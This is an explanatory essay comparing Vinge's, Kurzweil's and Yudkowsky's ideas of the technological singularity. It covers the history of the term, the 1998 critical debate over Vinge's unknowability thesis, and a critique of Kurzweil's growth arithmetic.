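# Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky on the technological singularity

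## Who divided singularity thinking into three, and what are the three?

The technological singularity is a hoped-for or feared break in history that technology would bring about. Writers disagree about what that break would be, and most discussions come back to Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky. All three expect technology to produce minds that outdo the human mind, but they differ on why that matters, how fast it would happen, and whether anyone can say in advance when it will come or what will follow.

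Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He claimed that people cannot foresee what happens after minds smarter than theirs exist. This is called the event horizon thesis, after the boundary of a black hole, which no light from inside can cross. Vinge once summarized his view in two points, which the economist Robin Hanson (1998) relayed to a mailing list in *Singularity*. The first is that superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for some more years. The second is that once it exists, progress will take forms "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

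Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, holds the thesis of accelerating change: technological progress builds on itself and speeds up along regular curves, which a forecaster can extend to future dates. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that each stage of biological or technological evolution uses the more capable methods produced by the stage before it, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes the result as an escape from the limits of biological bodies and brains.

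Yudkowsky is a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence and a founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expects an intelligence explosion, in which machines that can design better machines far surpass human intelligence. On his website, he writes that the singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", and he advises readers to forget the word "singularity".

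Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute until early 2012, grouped singularity thinking under the names of Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky in March 2011. He is usually credited with the three-way split, but Yudkowsky had published a closely similar division in September 2007.

### The terms

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Vinge (2010) speaks of humans who "create (or become)" such creatures, so the term can cover people with enhanced brains as well as computers. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which a system improves its own ability to make further improvements. A program would be doing this if it got better at writing programs and used that skill on its own code, but not if it only got better at chess.

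A quantity grows exponentially when it always takes the same time to double. If that doubling time is T and the quantity starts at N₀, its size after time t is N₀ × 2^(t/T). With a doubling time of two years, it grows about thirtyfold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty. The best-known example is Moore's law, which is an industry trend rather than a law of nature. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

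Exponential growth never reaches infinity at any date. To reach it, each doubling has to take less time than the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers (2016) explains how this might happen, with an argument he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and a short text by Yudkowsky from 1996. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the design work at human speed. The first doubling takes two years. The AI designers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so on paper infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is a finite-time singularity, growth whose formula reaches infinity at a definite date. Physical limits would stop any real machine before that date.

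Chalmers also points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent. A machine could, for example, keep getting faster without becoming more intelligent.

### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the early electronic computer, applied the word to history. In 1958, the year after von Neumann's death, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported that one of their conversations was about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching some "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

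That is one man's recollection of a conversation, and it leaves open what von Neumann expected to happen. Vinge (1993) quotes it in *Technological Singularity* and comments that von Neumann appears to have had normal progress in mind, without the superhuman minds that Vinge considers essential. On this reading, the oldest known use of the word is closer to Kurzweil's idea than to Vinge's, although von Neumann's point after which familiar life cannot continue somewhat resembles the event horizon.

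According to Elon University's collection of interviews with internet pioneers, Vinge first used the word "singularity" in 1982, on a panel at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where he proposed that technology would soon speed up the evolution of intelligence. In January 1983 he published an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in his list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The essay that spread the idea widely came ten years later, at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre.

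### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 people were using "singularity" in senses well beyond Vinge's. In a short essay on the Singularity Institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) tried to bring order to the discussion by dividing it into three schools of thought. For each school, he gave a modest core claim, an ambitious strong claim, and a list of advocates.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
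|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | To know what a smarter mind will do, one must be at least as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
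| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a feedback loop. | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

Smart is a futurist, and Toffler wrote *Future Shock*, a 1970 bestseller about the strain of rapid change. Good was a British statistician who described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

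The core claims are modest. The one about accelerating change is mainly a warning about human intuition. Yudkowsky argues that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, although change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than it was 5,000 years ago. Someone can accept this and still doubt that anyone can predict when AI will arrive.

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim of the event horizon with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, one must play at its level. Yudkowsky's table of advocates attributes a much stronger position to Vinge than Vinge took in his own 1998 summary, which used the phrase "less understandable" rather than "absolutely unpredictable".

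The strong claim about the intelligence explosion relies on an analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many further fissions each fission sets off on average. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to improvements in intelligence. If each improvement triggers 0.9 further improvements of similar size, the chain dies out after about ten in all. If each triggers 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred, and the chain goes on growing. Yudkowsky calls a process above the threshold of one "FOOM". The term later appeared in the title of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book in which his institute published his exchange with the economist Hanson. His claim does not require growth to follow a smooth exponential, but it does depend on the average number of further improvements each improvement triggers, which the essay does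 not measure.

Yudkowsky separates the three schools because their core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. He complains about writers who mash the three together into "Singularity paste". He also requires a school to have premises and a conclusion that differ from each other. In his view, the old FAQ of the Extropians, a transhumanist movement of the 1990s, fails this test because it defined the singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest, and nothing follows from that definition. He also mocks the newspaper version, in which some nerds expect some enormous nerd event.

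Yudkowsky's essay is less reliable on history. It credits Vinge with coining the word "singularity" and concludes that the event horizon is its original meaning, but Vinge's quotation of Ulam shows that von Neumann had used the word decades earlier. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, which introduces a 2008 interview with Vinge, David Orban dates von Neumann's version of the idea to the 1940s.

### What Vassar said

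The confusion that annoyed Yudkowsky was a practical problem for the Singularity Institute, because its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, presented the rival ideas together. Courtney Boyd Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, a report for Forbes on that year's Summit in New York, called Kurzweil the singularity's "main man" and noted that he bases predictions on principles such as Moore's law. In the same report, Vassar says that humans after the singularity will be as powerless as jellyfish are today, a claim that rests on the superiority of future minds rather than on trends such as Moore's law.

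Outsiders confused the two. In *michael vassar vs. weird things, round one*, a blogger named Greg had treated the Summit as part of Kurzweil's business. When Vassar objected that Kurzweil's organisations did not run it, Greg answered that Kurzweil sat on the Institute's board and appeared in all its advertising for the event. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer recalls that an earlier conversation, in 2008, went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a follower of Kurzweil.

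Vassar's own division survives in two records. The first, The Kurzweil Library's *Will supercomputing intelligences outsmart human-level intelligence?* (2011), excerpts a panel at the South by Southwest festival in Austin. In it, Vassar describes his own work as the "exploration and integration" of the visions of Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. He ties the three visions to three stages in the likely evolution of information processing. He expects their combined effect to be so large that the 22nd century will probably resemble the 20th less than the 20th resembles the Cambrian, the period half a billion years ago when most major animal groups appeared.

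The other record is *The SINGULARITY*, a page of notes by the novelist William Hertling, who was in the audience. It lists three things that Vassar said people mean by "singularity". The first is progress, a term that people want to replace because it now sounds old-fashioned. The second is superhuman intelligence of any sort, "as popularized by vernor vinge". The third is the intelligence explosion, meaning artificial intelligence and the feedback loops it sets off.

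Hertling's notes are undated, but he names the same panellists as the Kurzweil Library: the AI entrepreneur Doug Lenat, the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More and Vassar. The Library's item is from 18 March 2011 and places the panel in that week. According to SXSW, the technology part of the festival ran from 11 to 15 March. The two records therefore very probably describe the same session, held on one of those five days.

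Neither record is a full transcript. The Library took its excerpts, with cuts, from a summary by the blogger Michael Anissimov. Anissimov was well placed to report Vassar accurately, since he had worked or volunteered for the Institute, according to the programme notes for *October 21, 2009 Episode* (Cobb, 2009), a podcast that interviewed both men. Those notes contain no three-way division, and neither does the published conversation in The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe's *SGU Episode 218* (2009), where Vassar describes the Summit. Of the three labels now attached to Vassar's scheme, only "Vingean" appears in words attributed to him. "Kurzweilian" and "Yudkowskian" appear in neither record of the panel, so the attribution of the full set is second-hand.

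Hertling also preserves some of Vassar's reasoning. Vassar supported Vinge's view by citing his record of forecasting well by extending trends, as with computer-generated imagery. Vinge's method stopped giving answers past about 2030, so Vassar reasoned that he was probably right that a break lay there. This inference is weak because the method may give out at that date through a flaw of its own, and past successes at shorter range can't show whether the cause is a flaw or a real break.

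He based his argument for the intelligence explosion on deliberation. A few centuries ago people did very little structured, deliberate thinking, and even now it is a small part of all thought, yet it has achieved a great deal. Computers would deliberate far more, so intelligence should advance very rapidly. This argument alone supports a single large jump. An explosion also needs a feedback loop in which better minds build better minds, which Yudkowsky's essay supplies.

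### Where the two lists differ

Yudkowsky published his list three and a half years earlier, on the blog of the institute that Vassar later led. Vassar very likely knew the list, though neither record of the panel confirms this. He added the set of three names and their chronological order.

The names do not match perfectly. Hertling attaches nobody to "progress", and his notes mention Kurzweil only under Vita-More, who credits him with broadening the idea and bringing it to the mainstream. "Progress" as Hertling records it also lacks the argument that Yudkowsky requires of a school, though Hertling may have left it out of his notes. Vassar attributes the third vision to Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky names Good alongside himself, and LessWrong's summary of his essay names only Good. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a discussion site.

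The larger difference is in purpose. Yudkowsky separated three theses so that people would stop blending them. Vassar wanted to integrate three visions and made them successive stages, so that each could be right about its own period. This changes Vinge's idea considerably, from two points about what people can understand to a concern with what they can still control. In the excerpts, the Vingean stage comes first, and it matters because "superhuman collective intelligences" will probably end the time in which deliberate human decisions can steer the future by human values.

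The three men also didn't keep to the positions that bear their names. In *Vernor Vinge*, Stewart Brand, co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, summarises a talk Vinge gave for the foundation in 2007. Vinge called a singularity within the next few decades the most likely outcome. He expected self-accelerating technologies to lead to it, AI systems to surpass human ability with "shocking suddenness", and the world afterwards to be unknowable.

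## Why did Vinge think the future becomes unknowable?

Vinge came to the event horizon thesis as a novelist with a practical problem. A writer can make a character richer, stronger or older than anyone alive, but would have to be as clever as a far cleverer character to work out that character's next idea. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, lists among his early stories "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), whose hero is a chimpanzee with intelligence raised to the human level. A human author can write that character, but it is much harder to write a human hero whose intelligence has been raised by the same margin.

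By 1983, Vinge had turned this difficulty into a claim about history. In an *Omni* piece that year, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He wrote that this prospect already troubled some science-fiction writers because it ruled out realistic stories about an interstellar future. To write about a time more than a century ahead, he said, an author had to put a nuclear war in between, so that progress fell back far enough for the world to stay understandable. In a 2001 interview quoted in the same dictionary, Vinge gave his reason most plainly, saying that once a machine matches human intelligence, "the creative impetus would not be from us".

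In the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge tried another way round the problem by skipping the singularity. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, summarises the plot. A few people wake from suspended animation some fifty million years in the future and find no other humans or any trace of them. They have to work out what happened to humanity and who murdered one of their leaders. One character explains the empty planet by extending trends. Almost every measure of progress had grown exponentially for centuries, and by 2200 people could raise human intelligence itself. Within decades they could reach any goal that can be stated objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years later there would still be goals and striving, but he could not understand them. He calls this a singularity, a place "where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and says that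 those models are beyond his intelligence.

This character extends curves into the future, as Kurzweil would later do, and reaches a point beyond which he can't use them to predict anything. The survivors never learn what happened to everyone else.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge set out the full argument in his 1993 essay. It has three steps.

He first claims that technology will soon produce minds greater than human ones, and he names four routes:

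- Computers may become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Vinge concedes that people dispute whether a machine can equal a human, but thinks that if it can, better machines will follow shortly.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between person and computer may become so close that the user counts as superhuman.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

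Vinge was also more confident because there were several routes, and one might succeed where another failed. But the first three all depend on better computer hardware, so a stall there would delay all of them. Steady progress in hardware was also his reason for expecting the event between 2005 and 2030.

The second step is the intelligence explosion, a runaway feedback loop. Vinge credits Good with the idea and supports it with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection tests each design slowly, by letting the animal live or die. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals.

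From this Vinge concludes, as his third step, that existing models of the future must be discarded, because every forecaster has learned from a past in which human minds did the inventing. He offers only an analogy for what happens a month or two after the first superhuman mind appears, which is the rise of humankind among the animals.

Speed alone would not make the future unknowable. Vinge calls a human-like mind that merely runs very fast "weak superhumanity". Such a mind would reach results that no person had time to reach, but a patient person could follow its reasoning afterwards. "Strong superhumanity" means a mind that is better in kind. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at great speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. If not, speed cannot close the gap between a dog and a person, and a similar gap may separate people from strongly superhuman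 minds.

The event horizon therefore depends on strong superhumanity. Vinge expects strongly superhuman minds to communicate at much higher bandwidths than speech or writing allow, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to let their self-awareness grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He thinks the result would not fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds connected only by narrow channels. These predictions are reasons to expect a very strange world, but they are fairly specific for someone who describes an "opaque wall" across the future.

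### Three readings of "unknowable"

In his 1998 replies to his critics, Vinge explains that he borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity and mathematics, for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite. This leaves at least three readings of his claim.

On the mild reading, the future after superhuman minds is harder to predict than any earlier change was. This fits Vinge's phrase "less understandable" from his 1998 summary, and his 2005 talk, which described what comes afterwards as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". In a 2008 interview with Orban, he again spoke of a future that becomes difficult to comprehend.

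On the middle reading, people can foresee some general features of that future but none of the details. The character in *Marooned in Realtime* holds this view. He is sure that the vanished people still had goals and that he could not have understood them.

On the absolute reading, nobody can foresee anything past the singularity. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, quoted in Elon University's collection of predictions, Vinge says that things are "completely unknowable" past that point. He comes close to this view again in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), where he says that later events are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

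Vinge used mild wording in 1998 and 2005 but returned to the flatworm comparison in 2007, so his claim did not grow steadily more cautious.

On the absolute reading, nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected in 1998 that nobody would then have a reason to prefer one way of bringing it about over another. Vinge did not behave as if he held this reading. In 1993 he compared humanity to people who set off an avalanche and can still choose how it starts. In 2005 he argued that there is much more reason for hope if the transition takes years than if it takes less than a hundred hours. Both remarks assume that what people do now will affect the world after the singularity in ways they can partly foresee.

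### What a chess player can predict

Yudkowsky used Deep Blue to illustrate the absolute reading, but the example also shows what is wrong with it. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves because they could not play at its level, yet they still knew that it would play to win.

Yudkowsky's version of this reply appears on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that he helped to set up. Its article *Vingean uncertainty* is named after this state of mind, in which the consequences of a smarter player's moves are easier to predict than the moves themselves. According to another Arbital article, *Vinge's Principle*, an observer who comes to think more highly of a chess program becomes surer that it will win and less sure where it will move next.

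A spectator can predict who will win a game without being able to predict the moves, because many different games end in the same way. Suppose the spectator can imagine a thousand ways for the game to go and thinks them all equally likely. The chance of guessing the right one is one in a thousand, but if the program wins in 990 of them, the spectator should still be 99% confident that it will win.

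This defeats the absolute reading only when the observer knows what the stronger player wants. In chess, the rules define winning and the programmers build that aim into the machine. Elsewhere, predicting that a superior mind will get what it wants isn't very informative unless we know what it wants. That is harder to know under Vinge's strong superhumanity, because minds that merge, split and change size may not keep the same aims for long.

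Chess also limits the means a player can use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice facing a strong chess program, who cannot imagine everything it might do on the board but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. A mind acting in the wider world has no such limit. The chess reply therefore does not refute the middle reading, and anyone who wants to predict outcomes must first learn about the mind's goals.

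### The discussion of 1998

Vinge's critics put these points to him directly in a discussion organized by Hanson (1998), *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson thought that talk about the singularity usually ranged too widely to examine any one idea, so he asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. The debate then moved to the Extropians' mailing list, where anyone could join in from 6 to 20 September. Hanson had also invited Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson, all of whom Vinge cites in his 1993 essay, but none of them sent a comment. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted the discussion under the same title in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*.

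Vinge noticed that these commentators mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one.

The cryptographer Hal Finney attacked the analogy behind the claim in a post to the list, collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). People often said that posthumans would be to us as we are to insects, and that an insect cannot understand human society. Finney replied that insects probably don't understand anything, so the comparison should use what they do have, which is a working model of the world that guides them to food and away from danger. On that measure they cope with humans rather well. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, often rightly, and lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive among humans. By the same analogy, people could expect to predict the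 parts of posthuman behaviour that their own models can express, but would miss the rest.

Finney's argument works against the absolute reading, but his insects had an advantage that people would lack. Natural selection shaped their behaviour over many generations of contact with large animals, as those that responded badly died. People have had no such experience with superhuman minds. His examples show that a simple creature can adapt to a complex one, which is easier than predicting how the complex one will behave before meeting it.

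Hanson objected to a different comparison, between humans and goldfish. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas a creature at the human level can, and so should be able to grasp higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong version of unknowability, but he said that a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible to him over the past five or ten years. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, and would make decisions based on what a vast unconscious machinery sent up to it. Such a creature is fairly easy to imagine, because it would seem to us like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

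Hanson wrote on 7 September that he no longer thought Vinge literally meant "unknowable", and that the real dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that a billion years of further progress could produce a world we can hardly picture, but Vinge expected such a world within a few years of the first superhuman minds. Hanson took the underlying theory to be that progress speeds up as the processors behind it speed up, and he tested this against economists' usual measures, such as the growth of world output. Growth rates rose greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains ran no faster. They barely changed over the last century, even as computers became enormously faster.

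Finney answered that computers might have to pass a threshold first. He said their total power was still small compared with that of all human brains but would exceed it in a few decades. Hanson replied that even then he would expect a doubling time of perhaps two years, which might be too slow for Vinge's scenario. He was also unimpressed by the suggestion that new ideas would arrive faster than society could absorb them, since that had been true for a long time.

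Hanson's reply applies to unknowability as well as speed. An economist doesn't need to know what any firm will invent to estimate how fast output can grow, just as the spectator doesn't need to know the next move. But the method assumes many agents who compete and trade, and if one mind came to control everything, its aims would matter more than any law of growth.

Yudkowsky took Vinge's side. When Hanson complained that Vinge had not defended his claims, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that Vinge was busy and that a coherent analysis from a supporter counted too. He also asked Hanson whether the world would look unknowable to us after a million years of progress. If so, he argued, Hanson accepted the singularity and merely preferred it to happen at a comfortable speed. He and Hanson thus agreed that their dispute was mostly about timing.

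Another objection came from Michael Lorrey, a member of the list, who argued that people grow more capable as they approach the supposed wall and so can see further. For them the singularity would always lie ahead, as a horizon does. Vinge accepted this for anyone who became superhuman, but he kept the word "singularity" because "horizon" suggests that the same traveller arrives on the other side. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. One can call the child an enhanced embryo, but the phrase misses most of what has happened. On those of the four routes where people improve their own minds, the future may be unknowable only to people who don't and to the earlier selves of those who do.

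Vinge's final statement of his definition was his two-point summary, which he said leaves the form of the posthuman world entirely open. Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that Vinge meant only that big changes will come when superhumans do, and that Vinge held dramatic opinions about timing that he would not defend. Hanson's complaint is largely fair. The mild claim is easy to accept, but it gives no way to tell a change in kind from a very large change. The absolute claim made the idea famous, but Vinge supported it with intuition.

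Vinge did give up one bold idea, that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. He recalled having said this somewhere, possibly through a character. The physicist Michael Nielsen had replied that physics and mathematics limit every mind, however clever. For example, signals apparently can't travel faster than light. Vinge agreed that some clear goals are out of reach. Anyone who knows these limits therefore knows something about the world after the singularity.

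### Futures without a singularity

During the debate, Vinge also ranked the possible outcomes as of 15 September 1998. He ranked first a very sudden takeoff arising from large numbers of small networked processors. His second was that no singularity happens because people never learn to manage complex software.

Vinge had taken seriously from the start the possibility that the singularity would never happen. In the 1993 essay he considers the possibility that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which could leave the hardware of the time as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress would then level off early in the twenty-first century, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. People would have powerful machines, but none would ever become conscious.

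In 1998 Vinge moved the obstacle from hardware to software with a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law": the best possible software improves only in proportion to the logarithm of the power of the hardware it runs on. If hardware power doubles every two years, the best possible software improves by one fixed step every two years. After twenty years, the hardware would be about a thousand times more powerful and the software would have improved by ten steps. The next thousandfold gain in hardware would add only ten more. Vinge did not assert that the rule is true, and he admitted that he had no measure of how effective software is.

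Vinge suggested watching how programmers build large systems. If they kept using conventional, fully determined engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods that resemble biology, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Today's large neural networks, which developers train on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, look much more like the second case.

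Looking for such signs is more useful than asking whether the world has become strange yet. The novelist Bruce Sterling did the latter in a talk for the Long Now Foundation (2004), remarking that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. Vinge's thesis describes what happens to prediction once superhuman minds exist, so an intelligible world without them is, at most, evidence against his dates.

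Vinge's fullest discussion of how the singularity might fail to happen was his own 2007 talk for the same foundation. The foundation promotes long-term thinking, which by his account a singularity would make impractical, so he assumed for the talk that it never comes. In his scenario, software projects fail ever more spectacularly, buyers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can exploit, and Moore's law ends without reaching a physical barrier. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams, and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where the singularity was.

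He then sketched three longer futures:

- In "A Return to MADness", nations go back to the nuclear stand-off of mutual assured destruction, and civilisation may not survive it.
- In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and humanity has thousands of years for careful experiments.
- In "The Wheel of Time", disasters knock civilisation down again and again, and people rebuild it each time. Vinge feared that this was much more plausible than the Golden Age.

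Vinge was willing to sketch tens of thousands of years of a future without superhuman minds, although in 1993 he had declined to describe the second month after their arrival. He was less strict in conversation. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), he answered "About four hours" when asked how long the dangerous period would last in which AI systems could exterminate humanity but were not yet wise enough to keep it as a backup.

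Vinge did not claim to know much about the human futures either. Nobody can say how fast civilisation would recover from a collapse, or whether it could recover fully, because there has been only one human history to observe. Humanity has no other civilisations to learn from in the way a person can learn from other people's experience which drugs are deadly. This was one reason he wanted self-sufficient settlements in space. Over the centuries, hundreds or thousands of separate societies could develop independently and report the results to one another by radio.

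## Why did Kurzweil think the future can be dated?

Kurzweil came to forecasting as an inventor who had to time his products. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls noticing in the 1970s that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, not because the engineers can't make them work. He began tracking how fast processors, memory and communications were improving so that he could design for the components that would exist when a product came out. In the 1980s he started extending the same trends decades ahead.

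At first they led Kurzweil to the same limit as Vinge. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, ended with machines as intelligent as people, and he admits he found it hard to look further. By 2005 he still found it difficult, but he thought that people's power of abstract thought, though limited, lets them say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

### One S-curve after another

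Kurzweil called his theory the law of accelerating returns and developed it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the 2001 essay and the 2005 book. The theory centers on a feedback loop in which each stage of evolution supplies the tools for the next. For example, engineers use current computers to design new ones. Kurzweil adds a second loop in which people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

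Kurzweil argues that each technological method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then very fast, and then levels off near its limits. A different method then takes over and starts its own S-curve. If each new curve begins roughly where the last one flattened, a line drawn over all of them can keep rising exponentially.

Computing is his main example. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil compared 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected the law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to take over.

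Critics often object that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they have eaten the food. Kurzweil answers that technology draws on its own growing stock of tools and on the variety of its surroundings, neither of which runs out as food does. He accepts that matter and energy limit computation, but he doesn't expect anyone to come near that limit this century.

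Kurzweil's evidence shows that a new computing technology has succeeded an old one four times, but not that another must arrive, or how soon. He also measured speed per dollar instead of transistor size, and speed per dollar can keep improving after transistors stop shrinking. That measure is sensible for finding out what a buyer gets, but it is evidence about the price of computing, not about technology in general.

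### A growth rate that grows

Kurzweil plotted the 49 machines on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but their plot curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this double exponential growth, meaning exponential growth whose rate also grows exponentially.

Kurzweil explains this with a simple model. In it, computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power they have, so both grow exponentially. He then adds the money spent on computing, which has also grown exponentially. Knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to power per dollar multiplied by dollars spent, so its percentage growth rate rises as spending rises.

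The formula that he fitted to the twentieth-century machines is:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For $1,000, the formula gives roughly one calculation a day in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over fourteen months in 2000 and about eight months in 2050. For 2100 the formula gives around 10^58 calculations a second, which is a good reason not to trust a curve fitted to the twentieth century for predictions about the end of the twenty-first.

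Growth of this kind is extremely fast but never infinite, which matters for Kurzweil's disagreement with Vinge. In More and Kurzweil (2002), *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, the transhumanist philosopher Max More distinguishes the singularity as a "wall", beyond which nobody can say anything useful, from the singularity as a "surge" into a new era. Kurzweil prefers the second view and, like Lorrey in the 1998 debate, expects people who enhance their own minds to see further as they approach the singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec had shown him that his equations reach infinity under slightly stronger assumptions, but Kurzweil found infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy.

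### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil predicts that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He measures progress by how quickly one fundamental technical approach replaces another, and estimates that this rate doubles every decade.

The number comes from adding up the progress of ten decades, treating each decade as if it ran throughout at the rate reached by its end. The first decade then runs at twice the rate of 2000 and brings 20 years of progress, the second brings 40, and the tenth, at 1,024 times the rate of 2000, brings 10,240. The total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

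This overstates the result, because each decade reaches its top rate only at the end. Using the rate at the start of each decade gives half as much, 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 512) = 10,230 years. If the rate rises continuously, the total is 10 × (1,024 − 1)/ln 2, or about 14,800 years.

| Way of counting | 20th century, in years at the 2000 rate | Time needed after 2000 for 100 years of progress | 21st century, in years at the 2000 rate |
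|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's published figures | 20 (2005) or 25 (2001) | 25 years | about 20,000 |
| Rate at the end of each decade | 20 | 25 years | 20,460 |
| Rate rising continuously | 14 | 30 years | 14,800 |
| Rate at the start of each decade | 10 | 34 years | 10,230 |

Kurzweil very probably applied the rate of progress reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Long Now's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of a talk he gave, puts the next 90 years at 10,000 years' worth of change and the next 100 at 20,000. This method gives 10,220 and 20,460. He didn't use it everywhere, though. In the 2005 book, he expects the next twenty years' worth of progress to take fourteen years and the following twenty years' worth to take seven. Continuous growth gives about thirteen and seven, while the end-of-decade method gives ten and five.

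The choice of method doesn't affect his comparison between the two centuries. Ten doublings multiply progress by 1,024, so the calculation gives the twenty-first century about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth.

The assumption of a steady ten-year doubling is harder to defend. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that if progress doubles every decade, each decade adds as much as all earlier time combined. Humanity would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before 1992. If Kurzweil replied that the doubling was slower in earlier times, since he believes that the rate of acceleration grows too, then the twentieth century would have contained more than the twenty years of progress he allows it, and his ratio of a thousand would shrink. He also gives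 no unit for measuring a year of progress, so no one can check the total.

### From computing prices to dates

Kurzweil bases his dates on the price of computing, which is easier to measure. He estimates how much computing a brain does and asks when $1,000 will buy the same amount. In 2001 he estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he estimated that it would take 10^16 calculations per second to reproduce what each region of the brain does, and 10^19 to simulate every neuron and connection in detail.

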